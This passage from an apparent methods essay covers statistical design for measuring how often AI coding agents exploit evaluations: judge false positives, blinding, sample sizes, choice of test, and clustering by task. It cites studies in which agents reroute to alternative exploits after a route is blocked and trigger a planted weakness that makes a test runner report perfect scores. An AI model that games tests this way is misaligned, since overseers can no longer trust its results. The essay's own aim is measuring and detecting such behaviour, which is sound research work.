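Rogan–Gladen does no better here than ignoring the judge. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that purely human evaluation on Chatbot Arena had lower variance than any of the judges they tested. The last method does best because it concentrates human review where most of the exploits are. Perfect labels on all 1,750 rollouts would only reduce the error to 0.33 points.

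### When the block changes the errors

An agent whose route is blocked gets error messages, retries commands and looks for the cause, all of which a judge can mistake for an attempt to cheat. Suppose this raises the judge's false-positive rate from 1% in the open arm to 3% in the blocked arm, while the true exploit rate is 2% in both. The observed rates are then 2.8% and 4.7%, a rise of about two points even though the block caused no rerouting.

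With more rollouts, the spurious rise is more likely to be statistically significant. It would be significant in about 37% of experiments with 500 rollouts per arm, about 86% with 1,750, and more than 99% with 5,000. Correcting both arms with the open arm's error rates increases the spurious rise to 2.2 points.

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety defences for language models that process audio, shows how an intervention could cause such a difference. Human annotators checked 500 responses and found that the judge had wrongly called 43 unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly. A defence that produces more such responses would therefore cause more false alarms. The paper treats its measured attack rates as upper bounds, which is reasonable for each rate separately, but the difference between two upper bounds can overstate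 or understate the true difference.

The judge's sensitivity can also change. Liu and colleagues' model found subtler loopholes after each patch, and a judge may miss more of those. If the true rate doubles from 2% to 4% but the judge catches only 45% of exploits in the blocked arm, the measured rate is 2.8% in both arms and the comparison doesn't detect the rerouting.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how far off estimates from LLM judges can be when comparing two models, which has the same structure as comparing two arms. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from −49 to −19. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from −64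 to +53. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the gap at 14.9 points.

This judge was very poor at biology, with an $s - f$ of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. But the shared correction also failed on mathematics, where the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the two models. The models were almost tied, yet the correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. So failing to detect a difference in error rates between the two arms doesn't justify assuming that the rates are equal. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $s - f$ for each arm, with intervals, and also the difference in $s - f$.

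### Blinding and auditing

The evaluators should hide which arm a run came from, so that neither the judge nor the human reviewers know it. In SARSteer, for example, the annotators did not see the model, the defence or the judge's label. In a blocking experiment, removing the arm's name is not enough, because the transcript shows the agent running into the block. The evaluators can replace the block's error messages with a neutral marker. They can also ask the judge about specific actions, such as whether the agent opened the answer file, rather than whether the run looks suspicious.

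Researchers can also test the judge directly by inserting the block's error messages into open-arm transcripts and having it label them again. Nothing else changes, so any extra flags come from the messages or the judge's own randomness. Repeating this with transcripts of known exploits shows whether the messages affect the judge's sensitivity.

Each arm also needs its own audit. Reviewing every flagged rollout takes much less labelling than estimating the two false-positive rates, which would require about 770 human-labelled honest rollouts per arm to distinguish 1% from 3% with 80% power. If the reviewers are accurate, this review also makes the false-positive rate irrelevant. In the example with no rerouting, the judge flags about 49 of 1,750 rollouts in the open arm and about 83 in the blocked arm. Review removes this spurious rise, leaving about 32 confirmed exploits in each arm.

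Removing the false alarms by review is worthwhile even if the error rates are the same in both arms. It reduces the required sample from 1,750 rollouts per arm to 1,270, so about 93 reviews save about 960 rollouts across both arms.

Reviewing the flags can't reveal exploits that the judge missed, so people also need to check a random sample of unflagged rollouts from each arm. The audit of the Reward Hacking Benchmark found no exploits in 50 unflagged runs and 3 false alarms in 50 flagged ones. When a sample of 50 unflagged rollouts contains no exploits, the exact 95% interval for the share of all unflagged rollouts that contain one is 0% to 7.1%. An arm with 1,700 unflagged rollouts and 32 confirmed exploits could therefore have up to about 120 more that the judge missed. The true rate could be from 1.8% to 8.7%, and the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 21%.

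An audit of 100 rollouts that finds no missed exploits lowers the upper limit to 3.6%, and getting below 1% takes about 370 clean reviews. Even 1% of 1,700 rollouts would be 17 missed exploits, about half the confirmed number. So a small clean audit can rule out a judge that misses exploits on a large scale, but it can't show that the judge's sensitivity is 90% or that it is the same in both arms.

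Evaluators can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling the more suspicious unflagged rollouts more often and weighting each one in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. When Dobi and colleagues sampled content this way, the share of violations in their samples rose 6- to 11-fold. Selection still has to be random, with a known chance for every rollout. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such a method with judges that were biased, made highly correlated errors, or failed together on about 8% of cases. The method's error guarantee held in all three settings because the guarantee depends on the randomised human audits. The judges' accuracy affects only how many human labels the method needs.

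## How many rollouts each arm needs

Even with perfect labels, an experiment needs about 1,140 rollouts per arm to detect a doubling of the alternative-exploit rate from 2% to 4%. That number depends on four choices: the open-arm rate the evaluator expects, the smallest rise worth detecting, the acceptable chance of a false positive, and the power. Most evaluators set the last two at 5% and 80% by convention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends basing the smallest rise on the smallest change that would alter an engineering decision, not the change the evaluator hopes to report. If the developers would retrain the agent after learning that this rate had doubled, but not that it had risen by a tenth, the evaluator should plan to detect a doubling.

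### Deriving the sample size

Suppose each arm has $n$ independent rollouts, with true alternative-exploit rates $b_0$ in the open arm and $b_1$ in the blocked arm. If the block has no effect, both arms share one rate, which we take to be the average $\bar b = (b_0+b_1)/2$. The variance of each arm's measured rate is then $\bar b(1-\bar b)/n$, so the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2\bar b(1-\bar b)/n}$. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a measured rise is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

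If the block does raise the rate, the measured differences centre on $b_1-b_0$, and their standard error is $\sqrt{[b_0(1-b_0)+b_1(1-b_1)]/n}$. A normal variable lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. For 80% power, the significance threshold therefore has to lie 0.84 of these standard errors below the true rise. The true rise has to cover both distances:

$$b_1-b_0 = z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\frac{2\bar b(1-\bar b)}{n}} + z_\beta\sqrt{\frac{b_0(1-b_0)+b_1(1-b_1)}{n}}.$$

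Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\left[z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar b(1-\bar b)}+z_\beta\sqrt{b_0(1-b_0)+b_1(1-b_1)}\right]^2}{(b_1-b_0)^2},$$

with $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ for a two-sided 5% test and $z_\beta=0.84$ for 80% power, or 1.28 for 90%. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives the same formula.

Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes 1,141 rollouts per arm. With that many, a measured rise must reach 1.4 points to be significant. The true rise of 2 points exceeds that threshold by 0.6 points, and this margin gives the test its power. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses a slightly simpler formula, with the same variance whether or not the arms' true rates differ. It gives 1,138 if the arms are independent and each task gets one rollout per arm.

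The table shows rounded results for several pairs of rates. Fisher's exact test is stricter than the formula assumes, so the last column adds a standard continuity correction. The form used here comes from *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design*, a paper on a design used in vaccine studies.

| Open arm | Blocked arm | Per arm, 80% power | Per arm, 90% power | Per arm, Fisher's test, 80% power |
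|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 | 3,100 | 2,510 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,830 | 5,120 | 4,020 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 | 1,530 | 1,240 |
| 2% | 6% | 375 | 500 | 425 |
| 2% | 10% | 140 | 185 | 160 |
| 3% | 6% | 750 | 1,000 | 815 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 580 | 475 |

Raising power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more rollouts. A one-sided test at 5% reduces the 1,140 to about 900, but the evaluator has to choose it before seeing the data.

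In the three rows that double the rate to 2%, 4% and 6%, the expected number of exploits is about 23 in the open arm and 46 in the blocked arm. As a rule of thumb, then, detecting a doubling takes enough rollouts to expect about 23 exploits in the open arm. Many experiments have far fewer rollouts than they need. In Gomez's study, detecting the rise in heuristic solutions from 6.9% to 9.4% would have taken about 1,880 episodes per condition, and each condition had 360.

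### Why small rises are so expensive

The rise is squared in the denominator because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving the standard error requires four times as many rollouts. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the general rule that halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample.

At low exploit rates the factor is usually a little smaller. In the rows that start at 2%, detecting rises of 4, 2 and 1 points takes 375, 1,140 and 3,830 rollouts, so each halving of the rise multiplies the number by 3.0 to 3.4. The factor is smaller because a smaller rise also means a lower rate in the blocked arm, which reduces binomial noise.

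*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows how many rollouts it can take to compare ordinary benchmark scores. It draws on 60,000 rollouts from coding agents, with each configuration run ten times on a 500-task benchmark. At the median standard deviation between runs, 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 full runs per agent (4,500 rollouts), and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 (18,000 rollouts). These numbers don't carry over to a rerouting experiment, because the agents typically solved tens of percent of the tasks, and scores in that range vary more than a 2% exploit rate does.

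### Testing against the redistribution baseline

The table compares the blocked arm with the open arm. To show special persistence, the evaluator has to compare the blocked arm with the redistribution baseline, $b_0/(1-a_0)$. This comparison usually takes many more rollouts.

In the earlier example, half of the open-arm rollouts use the blocked route and 2% use another, for a baseline of 4%. If the true rate in the blocked arm is 6%, about 375 rollouts per arm are enough to show a rise above 2%. Showing that 6% exceeds 4% would take about 850 blocked-arm rollouts if the evaluator knew the 4% exactly. But the evaluator has to estimate the baseline from the half of open-arm rollouts that did not use the blocked route, and this uncertainty raises the requirement to about 2,860 rollouts per arm.

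So an experiment with 400 rollouts per arm could reasonably establish rerouting in this case but would have little chance of showing special persistence. Someone who treated the baseline as a known number would plan fewer than a third of the rollouts needed.

### Baselines from small pilots

The formula requires an open-arm rate before the main experiment has measured it, so evaluators often estimate it from a pilot. Suppose a pilot finds 2 exploits in 100 rollouts, so the evaluator plans 1,140 rollouts per arm to detect a doubling. An agent with a true rate of 1% has a 26% chance of producing two or more exploits in that pilot. Detecting a doubling for that agent takes about 2,320 rollouts per arm, so the planned experiment has only about 50% power.

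If the evaluator wants to detect a fixed rise of 2 percentage points instead, a pilot that underestimates the exploit rate can lead to too few rollouts. An agent with a true rate of 5% shows two or fewer exploits in 12% of these pilots. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 2,210 rollouts per arm, and with 1,140 the power is about 52%.

Jarmak warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can understate the variance, and repeats a recommendation to use at least 20 pilot runs. That minimum comes from reinforcement-learning experiments that compare average scores, and it is far too low for rare exploits. If the true exploit rate is 2%, about two thirds of 20-rollout pilots will contain no exploits.

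*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well pilot data predict the precision of a later evaluation. One test used pilot data on 15 mathematics questions to predict how much the spread of scores grows when a benchmark draws its problems from fewer templates. The median prediction over 20 pilots was a factor of 3.49, against a measured 3.52, but predictions from single pilots ranged from 13% too low to 16% too high. The required sample size grows with the square of the spread, so underestimating the spread by 13% would leave an experiment about 24% too small.

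Qiu also found that earlier systems' results on a coding benchmark were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new system. This works less well for exploit rates, because they vary so much between models. In Desai and colleagues' audit, they ranged from 0% to 26% on the same tasks.

A better approach is to run the formula over the range of rates consistent with the pilot. If the pilot found 2 reroutings in 100 rollouts, the exact interval runs from 0.24% to 7.0%. Detecting a doubling takes about 9,800 rollouts per arm at the bottom of that range and about 300 at the top. An evaluator who can't accept that much uncertainty needs a larger pilot. Evaluators also shouldn't plan for the rise they saw in the pilot. They tend to follow up pilots that happened to show a large rise, so the true rise is probably smaller.

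### Normal approximations and the dispute over small evaluations

The formula assumes the measured rates are roughly normally distributed. This is reasonable when each arm has 20 or more exploits, but with two or three the distribution is lopsided and has only a few possible values. The estimated standard error depends on the same small count, so if an arm gets few exploits by luck, its rate looks more precisely measured than it is. In the row from 2% to 10%, the open arm would be expected to have fewer than three exploits, so the row's figure of 140 rollouts is only a rough guide.

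Miller disagrees with Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, about how much this matters for language-model evaluations. Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normal even if the individual results are not. In Miller's view, the theorem covers any evaluation with finite variance and many questions, and more elaborate methods such as the bootstrap, which resamples the data, are usually unnecessary.

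Bowyer and colleagues tested the resulting intervals on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing each model's true accuracy uniformly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly. A Bayesian interval came close to 95% even in small samples, as did the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error at each candidate rate rather than at the measured one. The Clopper–Pearson interval contained the true accuracy at least 95% of the time but was too wide.

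The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Miller assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Their main practical argument is that it is hard to tell in advance when a sample is large enough, while the alternatives take almost no extra effort and do no worse in large samples.

For rare exploits, that argument is stronger than their simulation suggests, because most of their simulated accuracies were far from 0%. At a true rate of 2% and 100 rollouts, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only 87% of the time, because it has zero width whenever a batch has no exploits. Coverage is no better with a thousand rollouts at a true rate of 0.2%, since they also produce two exploits on average. An evaluator of rare exploits should therefore look at the expected number of exploits rather than rely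 on a cut-off of a few hundred data points.

### Choosing a test

Suppose both arms have 45 rollouts, the open arm has no exploits and the blocked arm has five. Several reasonable methods give different answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation (z-test) | p = 0.021 |
| Barnard's test | p = 0.026 |
| Boschloo's test | p = 0.036 |
| Fisher's exact test | p = 0.056 |
| Bayesian comparison, uniform priors | 98.7% probability that the blocked arm's true rate is higher |

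Fisher's test treats the total number of exploits as fixed. If the total is five, the probability that all five fall in the blocked arm is 2.8%, and doubling that to include the opposite result gives a p-value of 0.056. A sixth exploit in the blocked arm lowers the p-value to 0.026. No possible count gives a value in between, so the test's false positive rate stays below the 5% allowed. As the arms grow, the p-value for five exploits against none rises towards 0.0625, twice the chance of five heads in five coin tosses, so adding rollouts doesn't make that result significant.

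Barnard's and Boschloo's tests fix the number of rollouts in each arm but let the total number of exploits vary, as the experiment does. For every exploit rate the two arms might share, they add up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is the largest of these sums. The usual version of Barnard's test ranks results by the z statistic. Boschloo's ranks them by Fisher's p-value, so its own p-value is never higher than Fisher's.

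Taking the largest sum can make the test very cautious. In this example, Barnard's worst case is a shared rate of 50%, which is very implausible given 5 exploits in 90 rollouts. At a shared rate of 5.6%, the observed rate, the sum is 0.017.

The choice of test substantially affects power in small samples. With 45 rollouts per arm and true exploit rates of 0% and 10%, Fisher's test needs at least six exploits to reach significance and detects the rise in 29% of experiments. Boschloo's test needs only five and detects the rise in 47%, while keeping false positives at or below 5%.

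The Bayesian comparison starts with a prior distribution for each arm's rate and updates it with the data. With a uniform prior, the open arm's rate follows a Beta(1, 46) distribution and the blocked arm's a Beta(6, 41). Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing a few thousand samples from each distribution and counting how often one is higher, but here we can calculate exactly the 98.7% probability that the blocked arm's rate is higher. The result isn't sensitive to the prior. For example, a prior centred on 4% in both arms, Beta(1, 24), gives 98.6%.

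The 98.7% figure is not the probability that the agent reroutes. The model's prior gives no weight to exactly equal rates and treats the two arms' rates as independent. An evaluator who thinks that most blocks have no effect should be less than 98.7% confident that this one does.

Fisher's test also has a Bayesian reading, which Bowyer and colleagues take from a 1969 paper by Altham. The test corresponds to using a prior that strongly favours one arm, which in this example means adding one imaginary exploit to the open arm and one imaginary clean rollout to the blocked arm. With that prior, the probability that the open arm has the higher rate is 2.8%, exactly half of Fisher's p-value. The prior helps explain why the test is so conservative.

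Boschloo's test is a good default for a rerouting experiment with few exploits. Fisher's is acceptable if the evaluator has planned for the larger sample it needs. Choosing the test before seeing the counts matters most, because someone who tries all five methods on this dataset can report a p-value on whichever side of 0.05 they prefer.

The evaluator should also report an interval for the size of the rise. The textbook interval runs from 1.9 to 20.3 percentage points, but it assumes no uncertainty in the open arm because that arm had no rerouting. Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two arms, gives 1.1 to 23.5 points. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence of a rise but very little information about its size.

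### Reading a null result

When a test finds no significant rise, the evaluator should report the largest rise that the data allow. If both arms have 2 exploits in 100 rollouts, the measured rise is zero, but Newcombe's 95% interval runs from −5.2 to +5.2 percentage points, so the block could have more than tripled the rate. With 20 exploits in 1,000 rollouts in each arm, the upper limit falls to 1.3 points.

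Whether a rise of 1.3 points is small depends on how often agents used the blocked route when it was open. The displaced share is the rise divided by $a_0$. If half of the open-arm rollouts used the route, a rise of 1.3 points means that 2.6% of the stopped agents rerouted. If only 5% used it, the same rise means that 26% rerouted.

An equivalence test turns this into a formal claim. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest rise that would matter, and then tests the hypothesis that the rise is at least that large. The test rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin. (A full equivalence test also rules out a fall of the same size, but an evaluator studying rerouting usually needs only the upper side.) If each arm has 20 reroutings in 1,000 rollouts, the upper end is 1.1 percentage points, so the experiment passes with a margin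 of 2 points and narrowly fails with a margin of 1.

If the true rate is 2% in both arms, ruling out a rise of 2 points with 80% power takes about 610 rollouts per arm. Detecting such a rise takes more, about 1,140, partly because that test is two-sided and partly because the estimated difference is noisier when one arm is at 4% than when both are at 2%. Ruling out a rise of 1 point takes about 2,420 rollouts per arm.

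A large experiment can find a significant rise and also show that it is below the margin, which means the agent does reroute, but too rarely to matter for the decision. A small experiment often can't establish either that there is a rise or that any rise is below the margin. Jarmak argues that researchers should then report no verdict and state the smallest difference the experiment was designed to detect. For example, with 100 rollouts per arm and an open-arm rate of 2%, the blocked-arm rate must be about 12% for the experiment to have 80% power.

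Evaluators sometimes try to make a null result informative by calculating power from the rise they observed. Jarmak calls this circular, because a small observed rise always gives low power and the calculation mostly repeats the p-value. A power calculation is useful when the target rise is based on the decision the test will inform rather than on the data.

Significant results from small experiments can overstate the effect. With 100 rollouts per arm, the smallest rise that is significant under Fisher's test is 6 percentage points, from 0 exploits to 6. If the true rise is 2 points, any significant rise will be at least three times the true size.

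### What 50 rollouts per cell can rule out

*Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (Mouzouni, 2026) reports many null results with this kind of uncertainty. The study ran about 10,000 trials on seven models, with 37 system prompts. Each agent worked in a container and had to write a short function that passed some tests. The container had a planted weakness that made the test runner report a perfect score if a particular hidden file existed. Every prompt told the agent to respect all rules and access policies, and only one other sentence varied.

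Telling Claude Sonnet 4 that it was solving a puzzle and that there might be hidden clues led it to exploit the weakness in 38 to 40% of trials. Nine other types of prompt had no detectable effect. They included promises of a bonus, threats of dismissal, deadlines, flattering descriptions of the agent, and assurances that nothing in the container would persist. Each prompt had about 50 trials per model, and Claude Sonnet 4 exploited the weakness at most once for each prompt of these nine types.

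The study didn't block any routes, but comparing one prompt's trials with the baseline trials raises the same statistical question as comparing two arms. Mouzouni used Fisher's test, which needs at least six exploits in 50 when the baseline has none. If the baseline has one, it needs eight. The table shows the power of one such comparison when the true baseline rate is zero, before any correction for testing 37 prompts:

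| True rate under the prompt | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 8% | 21% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 20% | 95% |

Mouzouni estimates about 30% power to detect a 5% exploit rate against 0%, which is far too high for the test the study used. An uncorrected chi-square test would need only four exploits to reach significance and would have about 24% power, so the 30% figure may come from a normal approximation. The paper's broader conclusion, that the null results rule out effects above 15% but not rates of 3 to 7%, is still about right.

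The upper limits are given as below 7% in the abstract but below 14% in the table of null results. The exact 95% upper limit is 7.1% for no exploits in 50, 10.6% for one and 13.7% for two. The abstract's figure therefore fits only the prompts with no exploits, and the table's is higher than necessary for prompts with none or one.

This does not rule out effects that the study treats as real elsewhere. When the prompt described a capture-the-flag contest, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the weakness in 4 of 50 trials (8%). Mouzouni counts DeepSeek-V3 among the models on which the effect replicated, although the p-value is 0.117. If a prompt classed as null had a true rate of 8%, its test would have had about a one-in-five chance of reaching significance.

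Pooling trials across prompts gives tighter upper limits, but they apply to the average rate over those prompts. The 18 null rows that the paper lists for Claude Sonnet 4 contain about four exploits in 900 trials, which puts the upper limit on their average rate at about 1.1%. GPT-4.1 produced no exploits in 1,850 trials across all 37 prompts, so its limit is 0.2%. In either case, a single prompt could still have a rate of several percent if the others were close to zero.

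The study would have needed about 160 trials per prompt, roughly three times as many as it ran, for Fisher's test to detect a true rate of 5% against a baseline of zero with 80% power.

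## When rollouts are not independent

The sample sizes so far assume that every rollout is an independent draw, but rollouts on the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose that one task in ten offers an alternative exploit, that the agent takes it in 20% of rollouts on those tasks, and that it never uses one elsewhere. Its alternative-exploit rate over many tasks is then 2%. An evaluator who runs 1,000 different tasks once each will see about 20 exploits, and the estimated rate will have a standard error of 0.44 percentage points.

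An evaluator who runs 10 tasks 100 times each has a 35% chance of picking no exploitable tasks. The evaluator would then see 0 exploits in 1,000 rollouts, and the upper limit of the exact interval would be 0.37%, far below the true rate. If two of the 10 tasks were exploitable, the measured rate would be about 4%. Both evaluators run 1,000 rollouts, but the one who uses only 10 tasks learns mostly about those tasks rather than about tasks in general.

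### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. They write about success rates, but the mathematics is the same for exploits. Each task $i$ has its own exploit probability $p_i$. Across tasks, these probabilities have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. With $M$ tasks and $m$ rollouts on each, the variance of the measured rate is

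$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{Mm}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of tasks and shrinks only with more tasks. The second comes from chance within each task and shrinks with more rollouts, whether on new or existing tasks.

The two numerators add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is the variance of a single rollout on a randomly chosen task. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of this total that lies between tasks:

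$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\tau^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

Substituting it into the variance gives

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{Mm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}\bigr].$$

The first factor is the variance for independent rollouts. The factor in brackets is the design effect, the amount by which grouping rollouts by task multiplies that variance. The effective sample size is the number of rollouts divided by the design effect. In the example, $\tau^2$ is 0.0036 and the ICC is 0.18, so with 100 rollouts per task the design effect is about 19. The 1,000 rollouts on 10 tasks are equivalent to about 52 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.9 percentage points.

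Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025. As they added runs on the same 20 tasks, the estimate that assumed independence kept shrinking, while the other levelled off.

Gomez reports these quantities for the escalation-channel study, where the baseline hacking rate ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across problems. The estimated variance was 0.0592 between problems and 0.1310 within them, which gives an ICC of 0.311. Each problem had 40 episodes, so the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.311, or about 13.1, and the 360 episodes count as about 27 independent ones.

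That is the right number for estimating how often these models would hack on other problems of this kind. The standard error of the 23.6% baseline rate is then 8.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 if the episodes were independent. Even an unlimited number of repeats on the same nine problems would reduce the error only to 8.1 points.

The design effect is uncertain because nine problems give a poor estimate of the variation between problems. A standard approximation puts the ICC between about 0.16 and 0.63, which gives an effective sample size between 14 and 50. An evaluator planning another study shouldn't reuse the ICC of 0.31, because it pools eight models and comes from problems on which hacking was common. Gomez also gives an ICC of 0.26 from a regression model, but it is on a log-odds scale, so it can't be used in the design-effect formula above.

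### Using the same tasks in both arms

A blocking experiment compares two rates, and here the figure of 27 is misleading. If every task appears in both arms, a task on which the agent often cheats raises both rates, and most of its influence disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. What remains is the variation in the effect. Suppose the block changes the exploit rate by a different amount on each task, and these changes have variance $\omega^2$. With $m$ rollouts per task in each arm, the variance of the average difference is

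$$\frac{\omega^2}{M}+\frac{v_0+v_1}{Mm},$$

where $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the average values of $p_i(1-p_i)$ in the open and blocked arms. The variance in task difficulty, $\tau^2$, no longer appears.

Gomez's counts show how much such pairing can help when the groups are models instead of problems. The eight models hacked in between 4 and 25 of their 45 episodes at baseline, and in between 0 and 11 with both the policy and the reporting tool. The overall rate fell by 18.3 percentage points. The standard error of that fall is 2.5 points if all 720 episodes are treated as independent, 6.6 if the models in the two conditions are treated as unrelated groups, and 3.9 if each model is compared with itself. Pairing lowers the error from 6.6 to 3.9 because the models that hacked most at baseline also tended to hack most with the policy and tool. The paired error is still larger than the independent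 one because the effect varied between models. Grok 4.5 hacked in 17 fewer episodes, but Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 3 fewer.

Whether $\omega^2$ matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If the claim is that the block raised the exploit rate on the tasks in the experiment, those tasks are fixed, so neither their difficulty nor the variation in the effect adds uncertainty. The natural test shuffles the arm labels within each task and checks how often the shuffled data show a rise at least as large as the real one. Fisher's test on the pooled counts also works if each task has the same number of rollouts in both arms, but it is slightly too cautious because it treats stable differences between tasks as noise.

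The other possible claim is that blocking raises the exploit rate on tasks of this kind, including untested ones. This claim requires the $\omega^2$ term, and a strong result on a few tasks may not support it. In the opening example, an experiment on ten tasks, only one of them exploitable, could show conclusively that the agent reroutes on that task without establishing the broader claim.

Readers can't always tell which claim a published error bar supports. Milletarì and Kundu compare a model before and after further training on about 100 tasks in each of five business scenarios. For the booking scenario, they report pass rates of 0.534 ± 0.033 and 0.627 ± 0.035, with a gap of 0.093 ± 0.011. Without pairing, the error on the gap would be about 0.048.

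However, if each task had 20 runs, chance variation within tasks alone would produce the published error on the gap in all five scenarios. The published errors therefore appear to leave out $\omega^2$ and to describe only these particular tasks. After training, 62 of the 104 booking tasks improved and 24 got worse, so the effect clearly varied between tasks, and an interval for new booking tasks would be wider.

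### Three analyses of the same result

Gomez tested the fall in the hacking rate from 23.6% to 5.3% in three ways, each of which gives an odds ratio. The odds of hacking are the hacking rate divided by one minus that rate, and the odds ratio here is the baseline odds divided by the odds with both interventions.

| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-effects model | 9.2 | 5.0 to 16.8 | The effect is the same for every problem and model |
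| Stratified test | 7.0 | 3.9 to 12.6 | The effect is the same for every model, and each model's episodes are independent |
| Estimating equations | 5.6 | 2.1 to 14.6 | Different problems are independent, and there are many of them |

The interval for the stratified test is a calculation from the counts for each model, using the standard formula.

The mixed-effects model is a regression in which each model and each problem has its own starting level. For one condition compared with baseline, it has the form

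$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta\,x+u_i+v_j,$$

where $x$ is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. The term $u_i$ shifts the odds for model $i$, and $v_j$ shifts them for problem $j$. The model assumes that both kinds of shift follow normal distributions. The estimated spread is large: a problem one standard deviation above average has about 2.9 times the average problem's odds of hacking.

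The effect $\beta$ has no subscript, so the statistical model assumes that the intervention multiplies the odds by the same factor for every problem and AI model. It accounts for variation in difficulty but sets $\omega^2$ to zero on the log-odds scale. The data fit that assumption poorly. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked in 11 of 45 episodes at baseline, and a ninefold drop in the odds would have left one or two, but it still hacked in 8 with the intervention. The interval from 5.0 to 16.8 is therefore probably too narrow for new problems or new models. Random slopes would let the effect vary by problem and model, but nine problems and eight models give little information for estimating that variation.

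The stratified Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test compares the two conditions within each model and combines the eight comparisons. It doesn't account for differences between problems. This doesn't favour either condition in this study, because both used the same problems equally often, but the test can't reflect how the effect varies from one problem to another.

Generalised estimating equations model the overall rates and calculate the error from how the results vary between problems. The estimate of 5.6 is the odds ratio of the two pooled rates. Its error includes any variation in the effect across the nine problems, so this analysis comes closest of the three to answering the question about new problems.

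That error also shows that 27 is far too low an effective sample size for this comparison. On the log scale, the standard error is about 1.85 times as large as independent episodes would give, so the variance is about 3.4 times as large and the 360 episodes per condition count as about 105 independent ones. A design effect of 13.1 would have produced an interval from 0.8 to 37, which includes a ratio of 1, or no effect. Gomez, however, estimates that the study could detect differences of 7 to 8 points with 80% power, which is about what 360 independent episodes allow. Scaling by 1.85 gives 13 to 15 points.

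The estimating-equation method works well with dozens of groups, but with nine it tends to understate the error. A common partial remedy is to replace the normal distribution with a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, which widens the interval to between 1.8 and 17. The wider interval still rules out the possibility of no effect, so the conclusion that the interventions reduced hacking doesn't depend on the choice of analysis. If the effect had been much smaller, the wider interval might not have ruled this out.

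The three estimates also differ because odds ratios don't average across groups, which is unrelated to clustering. Suppose the hacking rate is 80% on one problem and 10% on another, and an intervention divides the odds by nine on both. The rates fall to 31% and 1.2%. The average rate falls from 45% to 16%, which is an odds ratio of only 4.3. A mixed-effects model estimates the ninefold effect within problems, while estimating equations give the 4.3 for the pooled rates, and both are correct.

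Differences in rates don't have this problem, since the average of the differences on each task equals the difference between the average rates. The simplest analysis for a rerouting experiment is therefore to calculate $b_1-b_0$ on each task, average the results, and base the test on how much the differences vary across tasks. With rare exploits, most of these differences will be zero, so a permutation test is safer than a t-test. If the block has no effect, each task's difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the evaluator can reverse the signs in every possible combination and count how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

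Tasks on which the two arms have equal rates do not affect the p-value in this test. If only five tasks show a difference and all five show a rise, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, whether the experiment had 500 rollouts or 50,000. With six such tasks, it is 0.031. An evaluator who wants to generalise should therefore expect to need exploits on at least six different tasks.

Tests on a few groups can also make evidence look stronger than a pooled test does. Between the baseline and the combined intervention, the number of heuristic solutions changed by 0, +2, −1, +3, +2, +2, +1 and 0 in Gomez's eight models. A paired t-test on these changes gives a p-value of about 0.05, while Fisher's test on the totals gave 0.28. The changes vary less from model to model than they normally would if episodes were independent. This could be luck, or each model may behave very consistently across its five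 attempts at a problem. Eight changes are too few to tell which, so the paired result is at most a reason to repeat the comparison with more models and problems.

### Dividing a budget between tasks and repeats

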